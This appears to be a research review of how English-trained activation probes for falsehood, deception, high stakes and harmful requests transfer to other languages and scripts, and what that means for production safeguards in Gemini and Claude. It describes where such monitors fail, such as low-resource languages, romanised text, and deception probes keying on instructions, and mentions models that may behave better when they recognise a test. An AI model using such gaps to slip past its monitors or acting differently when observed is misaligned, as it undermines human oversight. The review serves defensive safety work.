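Results for a language with very little training data come from Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*. Their detector combines statistics from up to 32 layers, such as the size and spread of the activations, and passes them through a neural network and then an ensemble of six classifiers. They translated two English question-answering datasets with Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested the detector on Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B. These are the AUROCs for Mistral:

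| Dataset | English | French | Bengali | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.984 | 0.962 | 0.891 | 0.785 |
| TriviaQA | 0.983 | 0.955 | 0.876 | 0.758 |

The decline follows the amount of training data, but its meaning depends on whether Alvi and colleagues trained the detector only on English, which they never plainly state. They describe the results as cross-lingual generalisation "without language-specific fine-tuning", which may just mean that they left the language model unchanged. If they trained the detector only on English, an AUROC of 0.785 in Amharic is fairly strong evidence of transfer. If they trained it on all four languages, the result shows that wrong answers are harder to detect in Amharic even when the training data includes Amharic examples.

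A detector could also score well on the TriviaQA test by recognising writing style instead of falsehood. The correct answers come from the original dataset, while a small model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote the wrong ones, and some of Gemma's style could survive translation.

Many people in India type a mixture of Hindi and English. To test probes on such text, Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, replaced some of the nouns, verbs and other content words in Hindi passages and questions with English ones, aiming for 40%. Probes trained on English alone had AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.939 on the mixture across three models, on average about 0.04 below the best probes trained on the mixture. Probes trained on Hindi did better in every comparison.

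The English-trained probes did better on the mixed text than English probes did on English, where the best AUROCs were only 0.77 to 0.84. Changing the language should not make a concept easier to detect, so the wrong answers in the mixed text were probably more obvious. Singh counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the reference answer, which would also reject a right answer in the wrong language. By this measure, Mistral answered fewer than 1% of the 2,242 mixed questions correctly, so its AUROC of 0.939 depends on at most 22 correct answers. Singh did not test English-trained probes on plain Hindi, so the study does not contradict the poor Hindi results that Datta and colleagues reported.

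### Judging whether a claim is true

A model's activations can also contain the right answer when the model fails to give it. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to label 1,500 claims as true or false in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. Outside English, the models' own verdicts had an average AUROC of 0.823, compared with 0.910 for linear probes on their activations. For Llama-3B in Arabic, the model's verdicts scored 0.523, which is close to guessing, while a probe scored 0.871.

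They appear to have trained these probes within each language, so the probes themselves don't test transfer. The model's verdict is a closer match for an English-trained probe. It comes from a fixed direction, the difference between the output weights for "TRUE" and "FALSE", and that direction works better in English than elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues tried to repair it by moving the Arabic activations to where the English ones would be:

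h ← (h − mean(Arabic)) R + mean(English)

Subtracting one language's mean and adding the other's removes the overall shift between them. The rotation R then brings the activations for 750 Arabic claims as close as possible to those for the same claims in English. Finding R requires no truth labels, but choosing the layers does. With corrections at up to three layers, the score for the Arabic verdict in Llama-3B rose from 0.523 to 0.841. Across all models, the method closed 75% of the gap between English and the other languages.

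A rotation changes directions but not distances, so it cannot add missing information. The rotation alone gave 74% of the improvement and the shift alone gave 43%, and their effects overlap. The shift alone would not change how a linear probe at the corrected layer ranks examples, but it helped here because later layers process the activations further. The result supports the idea that the direction representing truth can differ somewhat between languages, which a new threshold cannot correct. The same rotation has not yet been tested on a separately trained English probe, or in a language such as Amharic.

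Directions for truth can also fail within English. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that a classifier trained only on affirmative statements can learn a direction that does not work on negated ones. Two directions together accounted for both kinds of statement, in German as well as in English. Researchers therefore need to check that translated statements have the same form as the originals before attributing a failure to the language.

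### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues trained linear probes on synthetic conversations to flag those in which a great deal could go wrong. The stakes can be high even when the user means no harm. For example, if someone asks how much of a medicine to give a child, a wrong answer could be dangerous. A monitor could use such a probe to choose which conversations to send to a slower, more expensive system for closer review.

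Wiryadi (2026) translated the test conversations into Indonesian and applied the probes without retraining them.

| Model and layer | Mean AUROC, original | Mean AUROC, Indonesian |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 0.9046 | 0.8957 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 32 | 0.8972 | 0.8873 |

The loss is about 1% in both models, but the probes lost 6 to 13% when Wiryadi tested them on more natural conversations instead of synthetic ones like those in training. Wiryadi concludes that the second gap matters more for deployment. That seems right for Indonesian, since a developer would gain more from realistic training conversations than from translated ones.

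The result does not support much broader conclusions. It comes from a five-week project on a BlueDot course and covers one fairly well-resourced language written in the Latin alphabet. Wiryadi describes Indonesian as absent from the training data, but the data may still have included languages other than English. The near-perfect transfer may also depend on topic, since translation preserves topic and conversations about medicine or money are more likely to be high-stakes than conversations about recipes. A harder test would compare high- and low-stakes conversations on the same subject, such as a question about a child's overdose and one about how a medicine got its name.

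### Deception and the instruction to deceive

The highest score is for detecting deception, but it is also the hardest to trust. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on English lies told by Qwen2.5-1.5B and applied it to Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The AUROC was 1.0 in every language.

Nyoma got the model to lie by telling it to play a fiction game in which a false answer was correct. The honest answers came from short, direct questions about the same capital cities. A probe could therefore separate the two groups perfectly by detecting the game instructions, which mean the same thing in Russian as in English. Nyoma acknowledges this problem for a similar test across subjects such as geography and history, but calls the cross-language result the strongest and cleanest of the study.

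Nyoma tested whether the probe relied on length by adding filler to the honest prompts until they were as long as the lying ones. The AUROC stayed at 1.0, but the filler was a new cue because only the honest prompts contained it. Nyoma also trained a probe on the fiction game and tested it on a bluffing game with different wording, and vice versa. Within a single model family, the average AUROC was 0.873. This makes it less likely that the probe detects only one template, but both games tell the model to say something false. Nyoma also did not combine the change of game with a change of language.

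Direct evidence shows that probes can detect an instruction to deceive rather than the lie itself. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a system prompt told models to deceive, but in 29 to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples the model may have answered correctly anyway. The probe gave these examples the same scores as successful lies. A monitor that uses such a probe could flag a novelist's request for an unreliable narrator and miss a model that lies without being told to.

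Even within one language, a probe trained on one kind of lie can fail on other kinds of falsehood. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with several kinds of true and false statements and of lies. Many transferred well to one another, but a probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on five other kinds of truth, so it tended to rank true and false statements in the wrong order. Training on every kind together produced a probe that worked on all of them, much as training on several languages did for Datta and colleagues.

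A wording-only baseline would help show how much of Nyoma's result comes from the instructions. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes such a baseline for truth probes. A text classifier is trained on the same source data as the probe, but without activations, and applied unchanged to the new data. In one transfer test, the text classifier was 49% accurate and the published probes were 97% accurate, so wording could not explain the probes' success. In another, the training statements said that one number was larger than another, and the test statements said that it was smaller. The text classifier got every test statement wrong, and one published probe was right only 7% of the time, as if it too had learned the wording. A classifier trained on English words would recognise almost nothing in Russian, so to use this baseline across languages, researchers could first translate the Russian prompts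 back into English.

A fairer test of deception would give the model the same instructions in every prompt and compare cases where it lied with cases where it told the truth. Some of the material for testing truthfulness already exists. Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, had professionals translate TruthfulQA into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. They tested models' answers and found smaller differences between languages than they had expected. Researchers could apply an English-trained probe to those answers, which would test it on Basque, a language that is unrelated to English and has much less training text than Spanish.

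### Evaluation awareness and toxicity

Some probes aim to detect whether a model treats its situation as a test rather than real use, which matters because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it. No published work seems to have tested such a probe across languages. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829 for six probes, which leaves little room for a further drop in another language. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as an evaluation and once as ordinary use. Translating these prompts would take little work, but the datasets used to test the probe would also need translating.

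The nearest experiment, in *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), measured behaviour. It gave GPT-OSS-20B mathematics problems with either a formal Urdu header that resembled a marking scheme or a casual English header. The language and the framing changed together, so either could have caused any difference in the answers.

The most relevant results on toxicity come from tests of OMNIGUARD on Ukrainian and Thai posts, but Verma and colleagues did not train that detector on English alone.

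### Comparing the concepts

The studies measure loss in performance in two ways. Some compare an English-trained detector with one trained on the target language, and others compare the English-trained detector's AUROC in the target language with its AUROC in English. The table shows which comparison applies.

| Concept and study | Trained on | Tested on | Loss in AUROC | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
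| Wrong answers, Datta and colleagues | English | German, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu | 0.02–0.34 below a target-language detector | uses only the last layer |
| Wrong answers, Alansari and colleagues | English | Arabic | 0–0.36 below a target-language detector | features rescaled on the Arabic test set |
| Wrong answers, Alvi and colleagues | unclear | French, Bengali, Amharic | 0.02–0.25 below English | correct and wrong answers can differ in style |
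| Wrong answers, Singh | English | synthetic Hindi–English | about 0.04 below a detector trained on the mixture | very few correct answers |
| High stakes, Wiryadi | synthetic data without Indonesian | Indonesian | 0.01 below the original test | topic may reveal the stakes |
| Deception, Nyoma | English | Russian, Chinese, Spanish, German | none | instructions reveal the lie |
| Harm, Balani and Panda | English | nine languages | 0–0.09 below English on the easy test, 0–0.45 on the hard one | the two tests use different layers |

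The choice of model can matter as much as any difference between concepts in the table. With the same questions and the same kind of falsehood detector, the loss from English to Arabic was zero in Phi-4-mini and 0.36 in SILMA. This spread covers most of the range for all the concepts together. The losses in the table may look as if deception and high stakes carry over and falsehood does not, but the difference could reflect which models were tested.

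Performance also tends to drop least on tests with an obvious cue that survives translation, such as the instructions in Nyoma's prompts or the blunt requests in Balani and Panda's easy test. The capitals questions offer fewer such cues because they differ only in the place they name. To separate right answers from wrong ones, a detector has to pick up some of the factual information in the model. English-trained detectors did badly on this test, as harm probes did in low-resource languages when the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones. The capitals result also depends on the last layer, so repeating the test with a middle layer would show whether the concept or the layer caused the poor performance.

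## What follows for activation-based safeguards with users in many languages

AI companies already use probes to screen requests to commercial models, so a probe that works less well in Hindi or Swahili affects real people. How much it matters depends on what the company does when the probe flags a request and on how rare harmful requests are.

### Probes in commercial models

Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed a deployment in public versions of Gemini. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the best probes were about as accurate as a language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probes were also fragile when the input differed from the training data. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 13.7% of harmful requests in short prompts but 99.1%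 of those in very long ones. A probe that used the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens missed only 3.0% of the long ones, although its training data contained no long prompts. A change of language is another such difference, but the paper breaks down its results by prompt length, number of turns and type of attack, not by language.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic uses to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the activations continuously while the model writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning a small language model, scores the exchange as well. The system then combines the two:

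final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious vulnerability. Cunningham and colleagues don't report any of these results by language either.

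Anthropic's probe was probably not trained on English alone. Its training data follows the method of *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which varied its synthetic examples partly by translating them. The probe uses activations from every layer, including the late ones, which are more specific to each language. If it were trained only on English, it could come to rely on features of those layers that don't carry over to other languages. Translated examples discourage this, at least for the languages that the training data covers. The probe also scores the model's replies, whereas most studies of transfer score only the prompt, so their results may not apply to it directly.

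If scores shift in some language, the consequences depend on the design. Google DeepMind tested a system in which the probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, and a language model decides the cases in between, about 8% of them all. If Swahili scores shifted upwards, some harmless requests would exceed the upper threshold, and the language model would not check them. In Anthropic's system, a second classifier checks every high score, but the probe's score still makes up more than half of the final score. If the probe's Swahili scores were 2 points too high, the final scores would be 1.1 points too high. A downward shift is worse in both designs, because harmful requests with low probe scores never reach the second stage.

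### Missed harm and wrongful flags

Harmful requests are rare, so even a good probe raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million requests in one language, 1,000 of them harmful. The table compares a probe that catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones with a probe that catches 50% and flags 5%. The last two rows add a second check that confirms 90% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones.

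| | 90% caught, 1% false alarms | 50% caught, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 900 | 500 |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Harmful requests flagged after second check | 810 | 450 |
| Harmless requests flagged after second check | about 100 | about 500 |

About 11 of every 12 alarms from the better probe are false, as are 99 of every 100 from the weaker one, so refusing every flagged request would mostly turn away people who had done nothing wrong. A company that uses a probe only as a first stage can tolerate many false alarms, because the second check removes nearly all of them. But that check examines only flagged requests, so it can't recover the 500 harmful ones that the weaker probe missed.

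These figures are optimistic because the second check may misclassify the same requests as the probe does. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, using real attempts to defeat Anthropic's safeguards. A probe and a classifier should therefore correct each other's mistakes better than two classifiers would, but this may not hold in languages where both are weak.

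An overall refusal rate can also hide a serious problem in one language. Suppose a language makes up 1% of traffic, and the system refuses 2% of requests in that language and 0.03% of all other requests. The overall refusal rate is only 0.05%, but speakers of that language are refused more than 60 times as often as everyone else. The company would not notice unless it counted refusals by language.

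False alarms affect people with ordinary reasons for asking, especially those whose work resembles misuse, such as chemists and security students. Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the company's separate classifiers did. If the probe also raised more false alarms in Swahili than in English, a chemistry teacher in Tanzania writing in Swahili would face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged because of both the subject and the language.

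When a probe misses a harmful request in Hausa, the victims may or may not be Hausa speakers. Someone who gets help with a weapon could hurt people anywhere, but someone who gets help writing fraudulent messages in Hausa will mostly send them to Hausa speakers. The same community can therefore suffer both when the probe misses harmful requests and when it flags harmless ones. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so the company has to decide how much each matters.

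Google DeepMind made that decision explicit when it chose a threshold, giving a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that look like attacks. At the resulting threshold, the probe it selected for further tests flagged 0.7% of short ordinary requests and 6.7% of short security questions of this kind. A company that accepts this balance in English should check whether the same threshold gives a similar balance in Hindi, and should also report false alarms on the two kinds of harmless request separately in Hindi.

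### Test prompts in each language

A company can't tell from English results which languages need attention. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, gave eight open models harmful requests in up to 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with none of the 200 original English requests but with 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama-3.3-70B complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). A probe could show a different pattern, but these figures are a reason not to assume that English is always the safest language or that the gap is the same in every model.

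Each language needs harmless test prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones, because harmless prompts that are easy to tell apart from harmful ones can hide most of the probe's loss in performance in low-resource languages. Neuwinger and colleagues produced closely matched prompts by replacing the words that make a request harmful with an empty slot, translating the remaining template, and then filling the slot in the target language. An invented example is "How do I get ___ through customs?", with "heroin" in one version and "cheese" in the other. The two versions have nearly the same length and grammar.

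Fluent speakers who checked a sample of the prompts in 11 languages agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. Many of the prompts labeled harmless still seemed harmful to them, often because they were only milder or fictional versions of harmful prompts. A probe could therefore have a measured false-positive rate of 20% even if all of those alarms were reasonable. Native speakers should check the harmless labels before anyone uses them to judge a probe or set its threshold.

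More than one speaker should judge each prompt, since people disagree about what is harmful even when the translation is good. In *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), three people labeled each item in safety data covering 16 languages. Their agreement was only 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dropping disputed prompts would make the test easier, so it would be better to report their results separately.

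Translated prompts also miss harms that people outside a country would not think of. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers to write roughly 900 harmful prompts in each of eight languages, including Arabic, Serbian and Filipino. The writers labelled 34% of the prompts as local, meaning that the harm depends on a particular culture or history. One Filipino prompt is a question about why the Badjao, an indigenous group that the education system has left out, should not be educated. None of its words are alarming, so a probe has to detect the harm from the model's knowledge of the Badjao or from the question's premise that a group should be denied schooling.

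Verma and colleagues report that OMNIGUARD, an activation-based classifier they trained on many languages, flagged 94.3% of the prompts they took from this collection, compared with 90.3% for PolyGuard. This suggests that harmful prompts written by native speakers can be detected from activations. But the collection contains no harmless prompts, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

The same writers could add the missing harmless counterpart to each prompt, such as a question about which schools Badjao children attend. They also translated their prompts into English, so a developer can run the probe on both versions and see how much the score changes. A large drop only for local harms would suggest that the model lacks knowledge of the culture, a problem that changing the threshold would not fix.

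### Mixed and romanised writing

Many people type Hindi or Bengali in Latin letters (romanised writing) or mix in English words, and safety datasets often leave such text out. Aakanksha and colleagues collected romanised Hindi prompts but converted them to Hindi script with Google Translate before their experiments. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard model for 46 languages, instructs its translation system never to produce romanised Hindi. A probe could pass a test on either dataset and still fail on romanised Hindi.

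The clearest evidence that this matters comes from text classifiers rather than probes. *BanglaShield* (2026) tested safety classifiers on Bengali prompts in three forms. The scores are macro-F1, which averages F1 over the classes, with 100 as the maximum:

| Training prompts | Tested on Bengali script | Tested on mixed text | Tested on romanised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
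| Romanised | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |

A classifier trained on Bengali script scored no better on romanised text, at 39.4. Classifiers trained on Bengali script worked well on mixed text, and vice versa, so including a few English words did much less damage than changing the script. Results were stable across all three forms only when the training data included romanised text and at least one of the other two. Adding only Bengali script to a training set may therefore do little for users who type Bengali in Latin letters.

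A probe might do better, because the language model that supplies its activations may have learned some romanised Bengali. *BanglaShield* offers some support for this, since general language models lost an average of only 7.8 points on romanised prompts. But they started from a score of only about 38, so their scores had less room to fall. Singh's probes for wrong answers also transferred fairly well to an artificial mixture of Hindi and English, but they detect a different concept, and the Hindi words stayed in their own script. It is safest to test each form separately and to treat romanised Bengali as if it were another language.

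### How many examples a test needs

A few examples can be enough to move a badly placed threshold into a useful range, as Aziz and colleagues found, but not to show that the new threshold is safe to use. Suppose that a developer tests a probe on 32 harmless Khmer prompts and it flags none of them. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no alarms in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

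(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

| Harmless prompts tested, none flagged | Highest plausible false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A probe that raises no false alarms on 32 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate almost nine times the intended 1%. If 999,000 of a million requests were harmless, that test result would be consistent with anywhere from zero to about 89,000 false alarms.

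Even 299 prompts are enough only if the probe flags none of them. If it flags one, the developer needs 473 prompts to support the same claim, and if it flags two, 628. A good probe can easily fail the smaller test by chance: one that flags 0.5% of harmless prompts on average, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of flagging none of the 299. Planning for 500 to 1,000 harmless prompts per language is therefore more realistic.

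Checking a stricter limit on false alarms takes many more harmless conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their comparisons to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Confirming that rate in a single language would take about 3,000 harmless conversations. Google DeepMind's main set of ordinary short test prompts has 33,132 prompts, enough to measure a rate of 1% to within about 0.1 percentage points.

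The prompts also have to be independent of each other. The evaluation set that Neuwinger and colleagues built has nearly 500 fully harmless prompts per language on average. That many independent prompts would probably be enough to confirm a rate of 1%, but these all come from the same 200 English requests, and a probe that raises no alarm on one version of a request will probably raise none on the others. If all versions of a request counted as one example, zero alarms would leave rates up to 1.5% plausible. Developers also can't confirm a threshold with the prompts they used to set it, since they chose the threshold to fit those prompts. For this reason, Google DeepMind took its threshold-setting prompts and its test prompts from different sources.

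Languages with little data need a larger share of it set aside for testing. *HaloGuard 1.0* holds back 10% of its examples in high-resource languages and up to 70% in the lowest-resource ones. This leaves less training data where the guard model may need it most, but otherwise there would be too few test examples to tell whether the training had worked.

The most useful figure to report for each language is the share of harmful prompts that the probe catches at a fixed false-positive rate. If Balani and Panda's hard-test scores for Qwen follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with a separate threshold for each language, set to flag 1% of the harmless prompts, would catch about 94% of harmful prompts in English, 41% in Hindi, 11% in Swahili and 2% in Amharic. Hindi's 41% corresponds to an AUROC of 0.931, which many developers would consider good. The harmless prompts in this test are unusually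 difficult, so a 1% limit on them is stricter than a 1% limit on ordinary traffic.

Measuring the share of harmful prompts that a probe catches also requires a large enough sample. If a probe catches 90 of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 94%. A developer would need several hundred harmful prompts in each language to show that a probe catches the same share in Swahili as in English, to within a few percentage points.

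### Choosing a remedy

If a probe fails such a test, its developer has several options, which differ in the kinds of failure they can fix and in how much of the evidence for them comes from probes.

| Remedy | Most relevant evidence | Data needed | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each language | harm probes | labelled prompts in each language | harmful and harmless scores overlap |
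| Subtracting each language's mean activation | detectors and corrections for truth | comparable unlabelled text in each language | the texts differ in more than language |
| Multilingual training data | one activation-based classifier, several guard models | labelled prompts in many languages, usually translated | users write in a language or script that the data leaves out |
| Translating into English first | checks of translated safety data | a reliable translation system | the translation adds or removes harm |
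| Second check by a multilingual guard model | guard models, Anthropic's two-stage system | a guard model that works in the language | the probe never passes on the harmful request |

**Thresholds and mean activations.** A separate threshold for each language is the easiest fix when the probe still ranks prompts well. It can't help much in a case like Amharic on the hard test, where no threshold separates the two kinds of prompt. The system also has to identify the language to choose a threshold, which is difficult for short or mixed messages. If it misclassifies romanised Hindi as English, it will apply the English threshold.

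Subtracting a language's mean activation sounds like a deeper correction, but for an existing linear probe it is only another way of moving the threshold. If m is the mean activation for Swahili, the new score is

w·(h(x) − m) + b = (w·h(x) + b) − w·m

The last term, w·m, is the same for every Swahili prompt, so it doesn't change the order of their scores. The advantage is that finding m requires no harm labels. The shift that Ahmad and colleagues applied inside the model could do more than change every score by the same amount, because later layers processed the result.

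Developers can easily choose the wrong text for computing each language's mean. Suppose that harmless English prompts average a score of 0 and harmful ones 3, and that the training set has equal numbers of each. The mean score is then 1.5, and subtracting it moves a threshold halfway between the two groups to 0. If the developer computes the Swahili mean from real traffic, where nearly every request is harmless, harmless Swahili prompts will average about 0 after the subtraction, and the probe would flag about half of them. Computing both means from translations of the same harmless sentences avoids this, but the developer then has to move the English threshold to match.

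**Multilingual training data.** Training examples in other languages can change the probe's direction as well as its threshold, so they can help even when the English direction ranks prompts badly. OMNIGUARD provides the main evidence for this from activations, and several guard models are also trained on multilingual data. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard model meant to serve 100 languages after training on 13. It groups the languages into clusters and uses one or two high-resource languages from each, on the assumption that training carries over within a cluster.

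Script and language family did not reliably predict transfer for Aziz and colleagues' detectors, so a developer who trains a probe on Hindi to cover related languages should still test it on each of them.

Machine translation produces training data cheaply, but the data can be unlike real writing. Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard, a guard model, on 1.47 million translated examples and about 430,000 from real conversations with chatbots. Adding the real conversations made the model more robust across different kinds of data, including text that switches between languages. The real conversations also contained different harms, with sexual content much more prominent than in the translated data. If probes respond in the same way, a modest amount of real multilingual text could help more than further translations of the same English prompts.

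A system could translate each request into English and apply the English probe to the translation. The probe would then only have to work in English, and the developer would need no harm labels in other languages. But the system could not reuse the model's activations for the original request. It would have to run a translation and then process the English version as well, which would lose most of the compute savings a probe offers. Translating only requests that another method has already flagged as suspicious would take less compute, but would not catch the ones that method missed.

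The translation also has to preserve the harmful meaning. In the data that Kumar and colleagues checked, the majority labels for the English originals and their translations agreed very closely, at 0.94 on the same scale as before. This is encouraging, but they translated out of English, used only 50 examples per language and covered mainly well-resourced languages such as French and Japanese. Errors are more likely with Amharic, slang or romanised text. The model may also interpret the original, which it answers, differently from the translation, which the probe scores.

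**A second check by a guard model.** A guard model can review what the probe flags, and it has to process only a small part of the traffic. In the weaker case in the first table, that would be about 50,000 requests out of a million. But guard models also do worse outside English. Kumar and colleagues report these F1 scores for two sizes of PolyGuard, with 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | 7B, English | 7B, other languages | 0.5B, English | 0.5B, other languages |
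|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX (toxic text) | 91.3 | 83.2 | 92.3 | 71.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation, translated | 74.4 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 63.0 |
| MultiJail | 93.9 | 86.4 | 94.4 | 73.6 |
| XSafety | 72.1 | 35.3 | 70.3 | 33.2 |

On RTP-LX and MultiJail, the small guard model matches the large one in English but loses about 20 points in other languages, while the large one loses about 8. A company that chose the cheaper, small model based on its English results would get a much weaker second check for users of other languages.

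The low XSafety scores are harder to interpret. Verma and colleagues, who apparently counted every prompt as harmful, report that PolyGuard was 96.4% accurate on the same benchmark. Kumar and colleagues added their own labels because the benchmark was designed to test models' answers, and not every prompt is necessarily harmful. PolyGuard may therefore have flagged many prompts that Kumar and colleagues labeled safe. If so, its low F1 reflects false alarms or disputed labels more than missed harm. F1 combines false alarms and missed harm, so it can't replace separate rates of each for every language.

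Language coverage is the more basic limit. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), Meta's widely used guard model, Llama Guard, supports eight languages, and only Hindi and Thai are from outside Europe. PolyGuard's training data covers 17 languages but not Swahili, Hausa, Amharic or Bengali. PolyGuard can still work to some extent in languages it wasn't trained on, as its MultiJail score includes Swahili and Bengali, but Verma and colleagues found it much less accurate in low-resource languages. A guard model used as a second check in Hausa therefore needs the same tests as the probe, preferably on the same prompts, so that the developer can see how often both miss the same request.
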